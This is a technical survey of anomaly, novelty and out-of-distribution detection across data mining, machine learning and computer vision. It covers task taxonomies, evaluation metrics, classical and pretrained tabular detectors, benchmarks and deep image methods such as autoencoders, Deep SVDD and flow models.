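# Anomaly and novelty detection: how data mining, machine learning and computer vision detect, explain and adapt to unfamiliar inputs

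## The shared problem and the fields that study it

Anomaly and novelty detection is the study of how a system trained on one body of data can recognise inputs unlike that data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. Researchers in data mining, machine learning and computer vision now work on the problem, mostly under different names. Banks use the methods to find fraudulent payments, factories to find damaged products, and designers of image classifiers to stop a classifier from labelling kinds of objects it never learned.

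Suppose a biologist trains a classifier on wildlife camera photographs labelled with twenty species, including foxes, deer and badgers. The classifier assigns one of those twenty names to any photograph it receives. The biologist then gives it four new photographs. The first shows a fox lying on its back, a pose that almost never occurs in the training set. The second shows a raccoon dog, which is not one of the twenty species. The third shows a deer in thick fog. The fourth shows a badger, but someone has changed the pixel values slightly so that the classifier labels it "fox".

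A data miner would call the fox an outlier, a rare member of a familiar group, while a researcher in open-set recognition would call it a member of a known class and expect the system to answer "fox". The raccoon dog is a semantic anomaly in anomaly detection, a novelty in novelty detection, an unknown class in open-set recognition and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input in OOD detection. The foggy deer is a sensory anomaly, or an instance of covariate shift, and the altered badger is an adversarial example. Ruff and colleagues illustrate some of these terms with a collection of cats, in which a dog is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare breed) is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

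### The closed-world assumption and two ways it fails

Most classifiers are built on the closed-world assumption that every input in use comes from the same distribution as the training data. The wildlife classifier's twenty output probabilities sum to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "some other animal". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They describe such classifiers as failing silently, because nothing in the output warns the user.

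*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the joint distribution P(X,Y) to describe the ways the assumption can fail, where X is the input (here, the pixels) and Y is its label. Below, P denotes the distribution of the training data and P′ that of later inputs.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) ≠ P′(X) while P(Y) = P′(Y). Fog changes the pixels and leaves the mix of species alone.
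- **Semantic shift:** P(Y) ≠ P′(Y). The raccoon dog adds a label that the training data lacked, and since a new animal also brings new pixels, P(X) changes too.

The second formula is broader than the idea it is meant to express. If foxes rise from 10% to 30% of the photographs, P(Y) has changed although no new species has appeared. Detection researchers mean a label that had zero probability under P. Yang and colleagues include this condition in their account of OOD detection, where the inputs to reject have meanings outside the support of the known label space.

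A semantic change can also be small at the pixel level. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that resembles a dog, pixel by pixel, more than it resembles other cats. Their example of a sensory anomaly is a cut in the weave of a carpet. The object is still a carpet, and the fault appears only in its low-level texture.

Researchers disagree about whether a system should flag the foggy deer at all. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier stays accurate, while detection work concentrates on semantic shift. For high-risk uses such as medical images, they allow the stricter policy of rejecting anything that deviates from the training distribution. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) opens with the same difficulty, asking whether a noticeable change in the world is a novelty if it doesn't affect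 an agent's performance. Whether to flag the deer depends on what the classifier is for and how well it copes with fog.

Detection is the first of three tasks. **Detection** separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. **Explanation** gives the reason for the alarm, such as the part of the photograph that raised it. An explanation that identifies the kind of novelty, so that someone can choose a response, is called characterization. **Accommodation** is the system's response, which may be to discard the input, abstain, ask a person, learn a new class or adapt to new conditions. The biologist needs more than an alarm to choose a response, because the four photographs call for different ones. She might keep the fox under its usual label, add the raccoon dog as a new class, adjust the classifier to fog and discard the altered badger.

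### Placing the fields

Yang and colleagues sort the fields by four distinctions: which shift the task concerns, whether the known data form one class or many, whether the system must also classify known inputs, and whether all the data are available at once. Under the fourth, a task is inductive if the system learns from a training set and receives new inputs later, and transductive if it receives the whole collection at once and must pick out the odd items. The last row of the table is an addition to their scheme.

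| Task | Shift | Known classes | Must also classify known inputs? | All data at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the data counts as known | No | Yes |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one whole | No | No |
| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | No |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Many | No | No |
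| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Many | Yes | No |
| OOD detection | Semantic, in most work | Usually many | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Adversarial example detection | Covariate, on paper | Usually many | Usually | No |

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can illustrate the rows. In one-class novelty detection, the system trains on a single digit, and the other nine are novel. In the multi-class version, it might train on six digits and have to separate them from the remaining four. Open-set recognition can use the same split, but the system must also tell the six known digits apart. For outlier detection, the experimenter mixes a small fraction of other digits into the images of one digit and gives the system the whole set.

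OOD detection researchers usually take their unfamiliar inputs from a second dataset. A typical test trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and then presents it with house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Open-set recognition researchers instead split one dataset by class, and they discourage extra training data because it interferes with the theoretical bounds they want. Yang and colleagues regard the two fields as studying the same problem with different habits. Those habits affect the results, though, because a house number differs much more from a photograph of a truck than one digit does from another. A good score on a test with two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a single dataset split by class.

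Adversarial examples fit poorly in the table because every column describes the data or the task, while an adversarial example is defined by its effect on a particular model. Yang and colleagues list them under covariate shift, and adversarial defence among the uses of sensory anomaly detection. This is consistent with the formula, since the pixels change but the badger is still a badger. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes unintentional anomalies, which exist independently of the model, from intentional ones, which an attacker designs to make it err. A raccoon dog is unknown to every classifier trained on those twenty species, but the altered badger image may fool one of them and leave another unaffected. The attacker also tries to make the altered image look normal, whereas fog visibly changes a photograph.

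Other surveys draw the boundaries elsewhere:

- Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate anomaly detection from the rest by its training data, which nobody has cleaned and which may already contain anomalies.
- Bulusu and colleagues define a novelty as new data from *within* the training distribution, close to the reverse of the usual meaning, and go on to use "novelty" and "OOD" interchangeably.
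- For Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, open-set recognition looks for new classes within the same domain, and OOD detection for any outside input.

The framework also leans towards computer vision. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out two kinds of anomaly that matter to data miners. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a daily mean temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but abnormal in the Amazon. A group anomaly is a set of observations that look normal individually but are anomalous together, such as a burst of related network connections.

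In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) revised part of the scheme for models such as CLIP, which match images to written descriptions. CLIP was trained on so many images that "unlike the training data" is no longer a useful test, so an input now counts as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. A raccoon dog is OOD if the biologist's list omits it, even if CLIP's training images included many. Among papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used such models, they found thirteen on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection and none on open-set recognition, which they consider absorbed into OOD detection. They call outlier detection and semantic anomaly detection inactive. Their count covers only image research with vision-language models, not outlier detection in tables of payments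 or sensor readings.

### Different aims, one description

The fields also differ in why they detect unusual inputs. In data mining, the anomaly is often what the analyst is looking for. A fraud investigator has little interest in ordinary payments, and a medical researcher may search thousands of records for the one patient who survived unusually long. The designer of a vision classifier sees unfamiliar inputs as a hazard, and detection succeeds when the classifier rejects them and still labels familiar inputs correctly. Yang and colleagues describe novelty detection as using new inputs as material for learning, whereas anomaly detection treats them as possible signs of error, fraud or malice. The term "outlier" also implies a purpose, since analysts often remove outliers as measurement error before the main analysis.

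These differences help explain why the fields stayed apart, and the separation led researchers to repeat each other's work. Salehi and colleagues give the example of improving a detector by showing it some outliers from other datasets during training. Researchers published versions of this idea as "outlier exposure", "background modeling" and "semi-supervised anomaly detection", each time as something new.

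In August 2021, a workshop at KDD, the Association for Computing Machinery's main data-mining conference, brought these fields together. Its organisers were Guansong Pang, Jundong Li, Anton van den Hengel, Longbing Cao and Thomas Dietterich. *Anomaly and Novelty Detection, Explanation, and Accommodation (ANDEA)*, their summary of the workshop (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2021), presents the three tasks as active research in data mining, machine learning and computer vision. It lists five areas of this work: anomaly detection, OOD detection, open-set recognition and adaptation, detection of adversarial examples, and curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

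The speakers came from a similar range of fields. The call for papers, *KDD 2021 Workshop on Anomaly and Novelty Detection, Explanation, and Accommodation* (Pang, 2021), announced talks on topics including source code, visual data and planetary science. A second workshop followed in Washington in August 2022, and its summary, *ANDEA* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022), repeats the description almost word for word.

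The workshops define anomalies and novelties separately, although people merge the two in everyday language. The website of the second workshop, ANDEA (2022), defines anomalies as observations that are rare or differ significantly from the majority, and novelties as observations from classes unseen during learning. A novelty therefore need not be rare. If raccoon dogs colonise the valley, they may soon appear in half the photographs, and a detector that looks for rare observations will miss them.

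The organisers listed a fundamental theory of novelty as missing. Such a theory could establish which anomalies a system can detect and how much data and computation it needs. They named two more gaps: deep networks often fail to represent anomalies internally in a detectable way, and detection is only the first step towards characterizing a novelty and responding to it.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

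Nearly all these methods give each input an anomaly score, which rises as the input becomes less familiar, and the system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points x where the probability density of normal data, p⁺(x), is at most some value τ, so a detector that estimates this density can use the negative of its estimate as the score. With a classifier, the score is often the negative of the largest class probability.

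In an example with ten photographs, scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The five photographs of known species score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.75, and the last of these is the fox on its back. The five of unknown species score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Flagging scores above 0.50 catches four of the five unknown animals but also wrongly flags the fox. A lower threshold catches more unknown animals but raises more false alarms, so researchers need measures that do not depend on one arbitrary threshold.

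AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. In this example, the five unknown and five known animals form 25 pairs. The unknown animal at 0.30 scores higher than three known ones, the unknown animals at 0.55 and 0.70 each score higher than four, and the top two score higher than all five. The unknown animal therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

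FPR95 is the false positive rate at one demanding threshold, where the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. With only five unfamiliar inputs, it must catch them all, so the threshold must drop to 0.30. Two of the five known animals then raise false alarms, giving an FPR95 of 40%. A single hard case can dominate this measure. Without the unfamiliar animal that scored 0.30, FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.90.

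Papers compute FPR95 in two opposite ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, as in the calculation above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats familiar inputs as positive. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of them and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted. On the ten photographs, accepting every known animal requires a threshold just above 0.75, which also accepts three of the five unknown animals, so FPR95 becomes 60%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping the classes and negating the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

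Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose ten photographs in a thousand show unknown species and the detector performs as it did at the threshold of 0.50, catching 80% of unknown animals and flagging 20% of known ones. The biologist receives 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a detector that never raises an alarm would be right 99% of the time. Some papers therefore add AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones, probably a far higher share than a wildlife camera would record.

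## Finding outliers in tables of measurements

Data miners usually start without a classifier or labels. For example, the biologist's cameras might log a row with the air temperature, battery voltage and time since the last trigger for every photograph. Some rows come from faulty sensors, and nobody has marked which. The task is to rank the rows so that the faulty ones come near the top.

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, call the usual approach the "outliers-as-targets" assumption, because the analyst looks for statistical outliers and hopes that they are the anomalies. An analyst who looks for faulty thermometers this way can flag a working one that records extreme temperatures in a heatwave and miss one that is stuck at 12 degrees, since 12 degrees is an ordinary reading.

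The training data may also contain the faults the analyst wants to find. *Anomaly Detection*, a set of lecture slides by Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, distinguishes three settings. In the supervised setting every training row has a label, in the clean setting every training row is normal, and in the unsupervised setting the data are an unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous rows. Ruff and colleagues write the mixture as P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. They consider verified clean data rather rare in practice. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of fraud, where investigators can check only a small fraction of payments and the rest enter the records as normal.

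### Density level sets

The formal version of the task is to find the smallest region that holds nearly all the normal data. For a chosen level α, the density level set is

C_α = {x : p(x) > τ_α},

with the threshold τ_α set so that the region has probability of at least 1 − α and the smallest possible volume. For a standard normal distribution and α = 0.05, C_α is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and a detector flags everything outside it. A larger α tightens the region, which keeps out more of the contamination and raises more false alarms.

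This only makes sense if normal data concentrate in a small part of the space while anomalies do not. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods also implicitly assume that anomalies are equally likely anywhere. Contamination is then nearly harmless, because if p⁻ is constant, p(x) is (1 − η)p⁺(x) plus a constant, and ranking rows by p gives the same order as ranking them by p⁺. Contamination changes the order when the anomalies gather in particular places.

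Estimating the density p, the obvious way to find a level set, is demanding because it amounts to estimating the level sets for every α at once. Four older detectors use less demanding methods.

### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) scores each row by its mean distance to the k closest training rows. An early version by Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000) uses only the distance to the k-th closest row.

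Suppose a table pools temperatures from two loggers. One, in a badger sett, records 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 degrees, plus a faulty reading of 11.4 during a malfunction. The other, on an open hillside, records 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. With k = 2, the faulty reading scores 1.05, the mean of its distances to 10.4 and 10.3. Every hillside reading scores at least 2, so all five rank as more anomalous than the faulty one.

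Local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing each row with its own neighbourhood:

1. For every row, find its k nearest neighbours and record the distance to the k-th, the row's k-distance.
2. Define the reachability distance from a row to a neighbour as the actual distance between them or the neighbour's k-distance, whichever is larger. This stops very small gaps from dominating the result.
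3. Take the row's local density to be 1 divided by its mean reachability distance.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the row's own.

A score near 1 means the row is about as crowded as its neighbours. The faulty reading has a mean reachability distance of 1.05, and its two neighbours have 0.15 each, so its score is 1.05 / 0.15 = 7. The hillside readings all score between 0.67 and 1.25.

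### One-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues' one-class support vector machine, from 1999, estimates a single boundary without estimating the density. It compares rows using a kernel, a similarity measure such as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is near 1 for close rows and near 0 for distant ones. Using the kernel is equivalent to mapping each row to a point in a space with very many dimensions. Training finds the plane in that space that separates most of the points from the origin by the widest margin.

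Training a one-class support vector machine gives each row xᵢ a weight βᵢ. The anomaly score of a new row x is ρ − Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k is the kernel and ρ is a learned offset. Most weights are usually zero, so only a few rows determine the boundary. The analyst sets a parameter ν, between 0 and 1, that caps the share of training rows that may fall outside the boundary. To choose it well, the analyst has to guess what share of those rows are anomalies. The result also depends on the kernel parameter γ, which is hard to tune without labels. Deep one-class methods later replaced the fixed kernel with a trained network.

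### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou's isolation forest (2008) counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a row from the others, instead of measuring distance or density. Each tree starts from a random sample of the table, typically 256 rows. The algorithm picks a column at random, cuts it at a random value between the smallest and largest present, and repeats this on both sides until each row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A row's path length h is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the row, with a correction where the depth limit left several rows together.

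Unusual rows tend to have short paths. If one logger reports 60 degrees and all other readings range from 10 to 28, a random cut in the temperature column has a 64% chance (32/50) of falling between 28 and 60, which would isolate the faulty row in a single cut.

The score averages the path length over many trees and rescales it:

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here n is the sample size, H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and c(n) is the expected path length in a random tree of n rows. For n = 256, c is about 10.24. A row with a mean path length of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.24), or about 0.76, while a mean equal to c gives exactly 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies.

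The small samples also partly protect against contamination. If a table of 10,000 rows contains 20 identical faults, samples of 256 rows contain an average of about one fault for every two samples, so a sample seldom has enough faults to hide each other. This protection weakens as the share of faults grows.

### When anomalies are not in sparse regions

All four detectors can fail for reasons that have little to do with how they work. Emmott and colleagues organise the main problems by the ways in which applications differ.

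Anomalies can cluster and hide one another, an effect called masking. If the sett logger malfunctions three times and reads 11.4, 11.5 and 11.6, the faulty readings become each other's nearest neighbours. With k = 2 they score between 0.10 and 0.15, the same range as the sett's correct readings. To detect them, the analyst would need a k larger than the largest group of faults, but the size of that group is unknown.

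Anomalies may also overlap with normal data, as the stuck thermometer does. In security the overlap is deliberate, since intruders try to behave like ordinary users. Normal data can also look anomalous when they have heavy tails. Most card payments are small, but a few honest customers buy cars, and a detector that looks for sparse regions will rank those payments as the most anomalous.

Irrelevant columns can hide an outlier. Suppose every column has a variance of 1, and a fault adds 5 to one row's value in one column. Using that column alone, the expected squared distance is 2 between two normal rows and 27 between a normal row and the faulty one. Adding 100 columns of unrelated noise raises these figures to 202 and 227. The fault still contributes 25, but the squared distance between two normal rows now has a standard deviation of about 28. Emmott and colleagues observe that without labels,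 the user can specify the task only by choosing the columns.

Dietterich and colleagues base the choice of method on how predictable and how common the anomalies are. If the anomalies come from a well-defined probability distribution, as when a machine keeps failing in the same known ways, and make up more than about 5% of the data, an analyst can fit a mixture of two distributions, one for normal rows and one for faults. This works even when the faults form a tight cluster, provided that the two distributions don't overlap much where the data are dense. Assuming a well-defined distribution is risky when fraudsters change tactics, a new device can break in many ways, or the user's idea of an interesting case shifts over time. For anomalies of no fixed kind that make up 1% of the data or far less, they recommend outlier detection, which needs no model of the anomalies but fails if the anomalies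 aren't outliers.

### How much data rare patterns need

Dietterich and colleagues report that many outlier detectors learn very quickly, from perhaps 500 to 2,000 examples. This is surprising because the theory of density estimation would suggest that outlier detection in many dimensions needs far more data. The error of a standard kernel density estimate in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of rows. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as many rows in one dimension, 64 times as many in 20 dimensions, and 67 million times as many in 100.

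In *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues argue that successful detectors work by estimating how often the data fall into certain regions, or patterns, rather than the density at each point, which is much harder to estimate. The patterns of an isolation forest are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

For a pattern h, let P(h) be the probability that a row falls inside it and U(h) the probability under a reference distribution, usually the uniform one. The lower the ratio f(h) = P(h)/U(h), the rarer the pattern is compared with chance. A box that covers 10% of the space and holds 0.1% of the rows has f = 0.01. A pattern is τ-rare if f(h) ≤ τ, and a row is a τ-outlier if it lies in at least one τ-rare pattern. The set of patterns must be limited, because in a rich enough set every row would lie in some nearly empty pattern.

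Their algorithm estimates f(h) by counting training rows and flags a new row if any pattern containing it has an estimate of at most τ + ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then flags every τ-outlier and accepts every row that lies only in patterns with f above τ + ε. It may treat the cases in between either way. For a finite set ℋ of patterns, the number of training rows it needs is of the order

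N = O((1/ε²)(log |ℋ| + log(1/δ))).

For infinite sets, a measure of complexity called the VC dimension replaces log |ℋ|, up to a logarithmic factor. The VC dimension of axis-parallel boxes is 2d, so it grows linearly with the number of columns.

The notation omits a constant that matters. The full bound in the proof is N ≥ 2/(ε²U²) · ln(2|ℋ|/δ), where U is the size of the smallest pattern. With a million patterns, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and no pattern smaller than a tenth of the space, the bound requires about 14,000 rows. A thousand times as many patterns would raise that to only 19,500, but patterns half the size would quadruple it to 56,000. The theorem therefore explains the mild effect of dimension better than it explains the figure of 500 to 2,000 rows. Dietterich and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes patterns fixed in advance, whereas an isolation forest draws its boxes from the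 data. The guarantee covers only rare patterns, so no amount of data will expose a stuck thermometer whose readings match no rare pattern. One practical benefit is that the rare pattern gives a reason for the alarm.

### The first large benchmarks

Before 2015, most papers tested detectors on a few datasets, often private or very easy ones. Emmott and colleagues built their tests from 19 public datasets in the UC Irvine repository, each with at least 1,000 rows and at most 200 numerical columns. They used the meaning of the original labels to relabel each row as normal or anomalous, so that the two groups came from different real processes.

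They then varied the problem systematically. To measure how closely an anomaly resembled normal rows, they trained a supervised classifier and used the probability it gave to "normal". They sampled anomalies to reach a target frequency, selected them to be clustered or scattered, and created irrelevant columns by shuffling the values of existing ones. The slides by Dietterich and colleagues list 15 of the source datasets and report 25,685 resulting benchmarks. The group ran eight detectors on them, discarded the benchmarks on which no detector beat random guessing, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the detector from the effects of other factors.

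Isolation forest performed best. The one-class support vector machine and a close relative, support vector data description, performed badly, and the other five detectors, including LOF, scored very similarly to each other. The choice of dataset affected the score most, followed by the frequency of anomalies and then the choice of detector. When a paper reports that a detector won on five datasets, the choice of datasets may therefore explain the result.

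ADBench, which Han and colleagues published in 2022, became the standard test. According to *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), it covers 30 algorithms and 57 datasets, of which 47 are ordinary tables and 10 consist of features that pretrained networks extracted from images or text. Bershtman and Cohen report that its main conclusion was that no unsupervised detector reliably outperformed the others.

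Later work found faults in ADBench. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, list near-duplicate datasets, a wine dataset with only ten anomalies, and several tables so easy that most algorithms exceed an AUROC of 0.9. They also argue that ADBench mostly contains global outliers, rows that stand out in many columns at once, as if someone had added Gaussian noise. Their evidence is indirect. The detectors with the best published results on ADBench, a diffusion-based method named DTE followed by plain kNN, both measure distance over all columns together, which suits such outliers. They show that the simplest version of DTE ranks rows exactly as the mean squared distance to the k nearest neighbours does. Bershtman and Cohen found that, for the twelve smallest datasets, the official code duplicates rows before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test rows also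 appear in the training data.

### Pretrained detectors and recent comparisons

*MacrOData* replaces ADBench's 57 datasets with 2,446. Of these, 790 contain real faults, frauds and failures, 856 are made from classification datasets by treating one class as normal, and 800 are synthetic. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) extends ADBench to video and tests 36 algorithms that learn from incomplete labels.

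Pretrained models for tables are the newer alternatives. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes OutFormer, a 45-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It was trained entirely on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. These tables come from three families of random generators and contain five kinds of outlier, including rows that have no extreme values but break the usual relation between columns. For a new table, the analyst supplies normal rows as context, and OutFormer scores further rows without training on that table. The analyst therefore doesn't need to choose settings such as k or ν.

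On *MacrOData*, OutFormer had the best average rank of 14 methods by AUPR, at 4.84. An ensemble of Gaussian mixture models, a classical method, ranked 4.88 but was much slower. LOF ranked 6.20, kNN 6.68, the one-class support vector machine 8.15 and isolation forest 9.56, third from last. The test favours OutFormer because OutFormer's developers also built the benchmark and because, according to *From Zero to Hero*, the 800 synthetic tables came from the same generators as OutFormer's training data. On about 1,500 real datasets, OutFormer still had a statistically significant lead on AUPR, but on AUROC it was statistically tied with kNN and with the version of DTE that is effectively kNN.

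Isolation forest's fall from first place to twelfth has a likely cause, because every training set in *MacrOData* is clean. Bershtman and Cohen ran 18 methods on the 47 ADBench tables twice, once with clean training data and once with anomalies left in at their natural rate. They added two detectors of their own, ZEN and FOCUS, built on TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables to predict labels. The mean AUROC of the main methods was:

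| Detector | Clean training data | Contaminated training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 | 0.112 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.829 | 0.654 | 0.175 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.055 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.032 |
| ZEN | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.055 |
| FOCUS | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.059 |

The neighbour-based detectors' scores fall the most, as expected from the masking example. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) supports the figures in the contaminated column with a separate unsupervised run on the same 47 tables, where isolation forest scored 0.762, kNN 0.729 and LOF 0.658. Its own detector, WAND, scored 0.777 without any pretraining.

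ZEN applies the kNN rule to TabPFN's internal representation of each row. That step alone gave 0.741 on contaminated data, hardly better than kNN on the raw columns. The largest gain, 0.028, came from a correction for contamination. ZEN measures how isolated each training row is and divides distances to that row by a trust weight, which is low for isolated rows. As a result, a new fault no longer looks normal just because it is close to an old one in the training data. FOCUS adds a short round of training on the table itself. Both methods need a graphics processor, and Bershtman and Cohen tested them on at most 10,000 rows per table.

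For a table that may contain unlabeled anomalies, FOCUS has the best published average, and isolation forest is the strongest of the four classical detectors. When the data is verified to be clean, FOCUS has the highest mean AUROC, but kNN has a better average rank across the 47 tables. Bershtman and Cohen did not test OutFormer, which assumes clean context rows, so the two pretrained approaches have not been compared directly.

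## Learning what normal images look like

An image can also be stored as a row in a table, with one column for each colour value of each pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 columns. The detectors in the previous section do badly on these rows because a pixel's value carries little information on its own. If a deer takes one step to the left, thousands of columns change, although nothing about the photograph is unusual.

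Suppose a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels shows a carpet with alternating vertical black and white threads, each one pixel wide, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the squared distance between the two images is 10,000. A burn that blackens a square of 10 by 10 pixels changes only the 50 white ones, a squared distance of 50. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares these images with the original pixel by pixel would therefore give the undamaged carpet a much higher anomaly score than the burnt one.

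Deep methods therefore learn a feature map, a neural network φ_ω with weights ω that turns the pixels into more useful numbers. Ruff and colleagues describe detectors by their feature map and their model of normal data. They find the same three models in shallow detectors, which fix the feature map in advance, and in deep detectors, which learn it.

| What the detector models | Shallow example | Deep example | Anomaly score |
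|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed form of normal data | Principal component analysis | Autoencoder | Reconstruction error |
| A boundary around normal data | Support vector data description (SVDD) | Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre |
| The density of normal data | Kernel density estimate | Variational autoencoder, flow | Negative log-likelihood |

### Autoencoders

In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image x into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds an image x̂ from the code. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over normal images, and this squared error is also the anomaly score of a new image. Principal component analysis minimises the same error, but only with linear maps.

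Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and normally agree. If a linear code can hold only one number, the best code is their average. The row (12, 12) comes back unchanged, while (10, 20) comes back as (15, 15), with a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. The weakness is that (60, 60) also comes back unchanged and scores zero, even if 60 degrees is an absurd temperature.

Ruff and colleagues list good reconstruction of anomalies among the typical failures of reconstruction-based detection. An image autoencoder that has learned to draw edges may also redraw a scratch. A larger code makes this more likely, and a code as large as the image would let the network copy everything. With a very small code, the decoder blurs fine texture in normal images, which causes false alarms.

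### Deep SVDD and collapse

SVDD looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the normal data after a fixed feature map. Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and another group of colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the feature map so that the data fit tightly around a centre c:

minimise over ω: (1/n) Σ ‖φ_ω(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖ω‖²

The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ_ω(x) − c‖².

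This objective has a useless solution. A network that maps every image to c, whether it shows a perfect carpet or a burnt one, brings the first term to zero. The shallow version can't collapse like this because its feature map is fixed. Deep SVDD needs three precautions:

- Training must not move c. The usual choice is the average output of the untrained network on the training images. If c could move, setting c and all the weights to zero would minimise the objective exactly.
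- The layers have no bias terms, the constants that a network normally adds to its activations. With them, a network could ignore the image and output c.
- The activation functions are unbounded. A bounded one can saturate, giving nearly the same value for every image, and then serve as a bias term.

These precautions rule out the simplest collapsed networks. They don't ensure that the remaining features respond to the defects an inspector cares about.

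### When unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods

Deep generative models seemed to offer a more principled score, since they estimate the density that defines an anomaly. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the preceding ones and multiplies the results. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses random codes and gives a lower bound on the likelihood. A flow such as Glow turns the image into a vector z = f(x) through invertible steps and compares z with a standard normal distribution. Its log-likelihood is exact:

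log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|

Here |∂f/∂x| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would therefore have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs instead of the house numbers.

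The same happened when they trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 bits for clothing against 1.833 for digits), and PixelCNN and the VAE gave the same result on both pairs of datasets. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping the training early would not have helped. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

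At first the stretching term seemed to be responsible, because it was much higher for house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and the house numbers still received higher likelihoods. Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have about the same average but a smaller variance.

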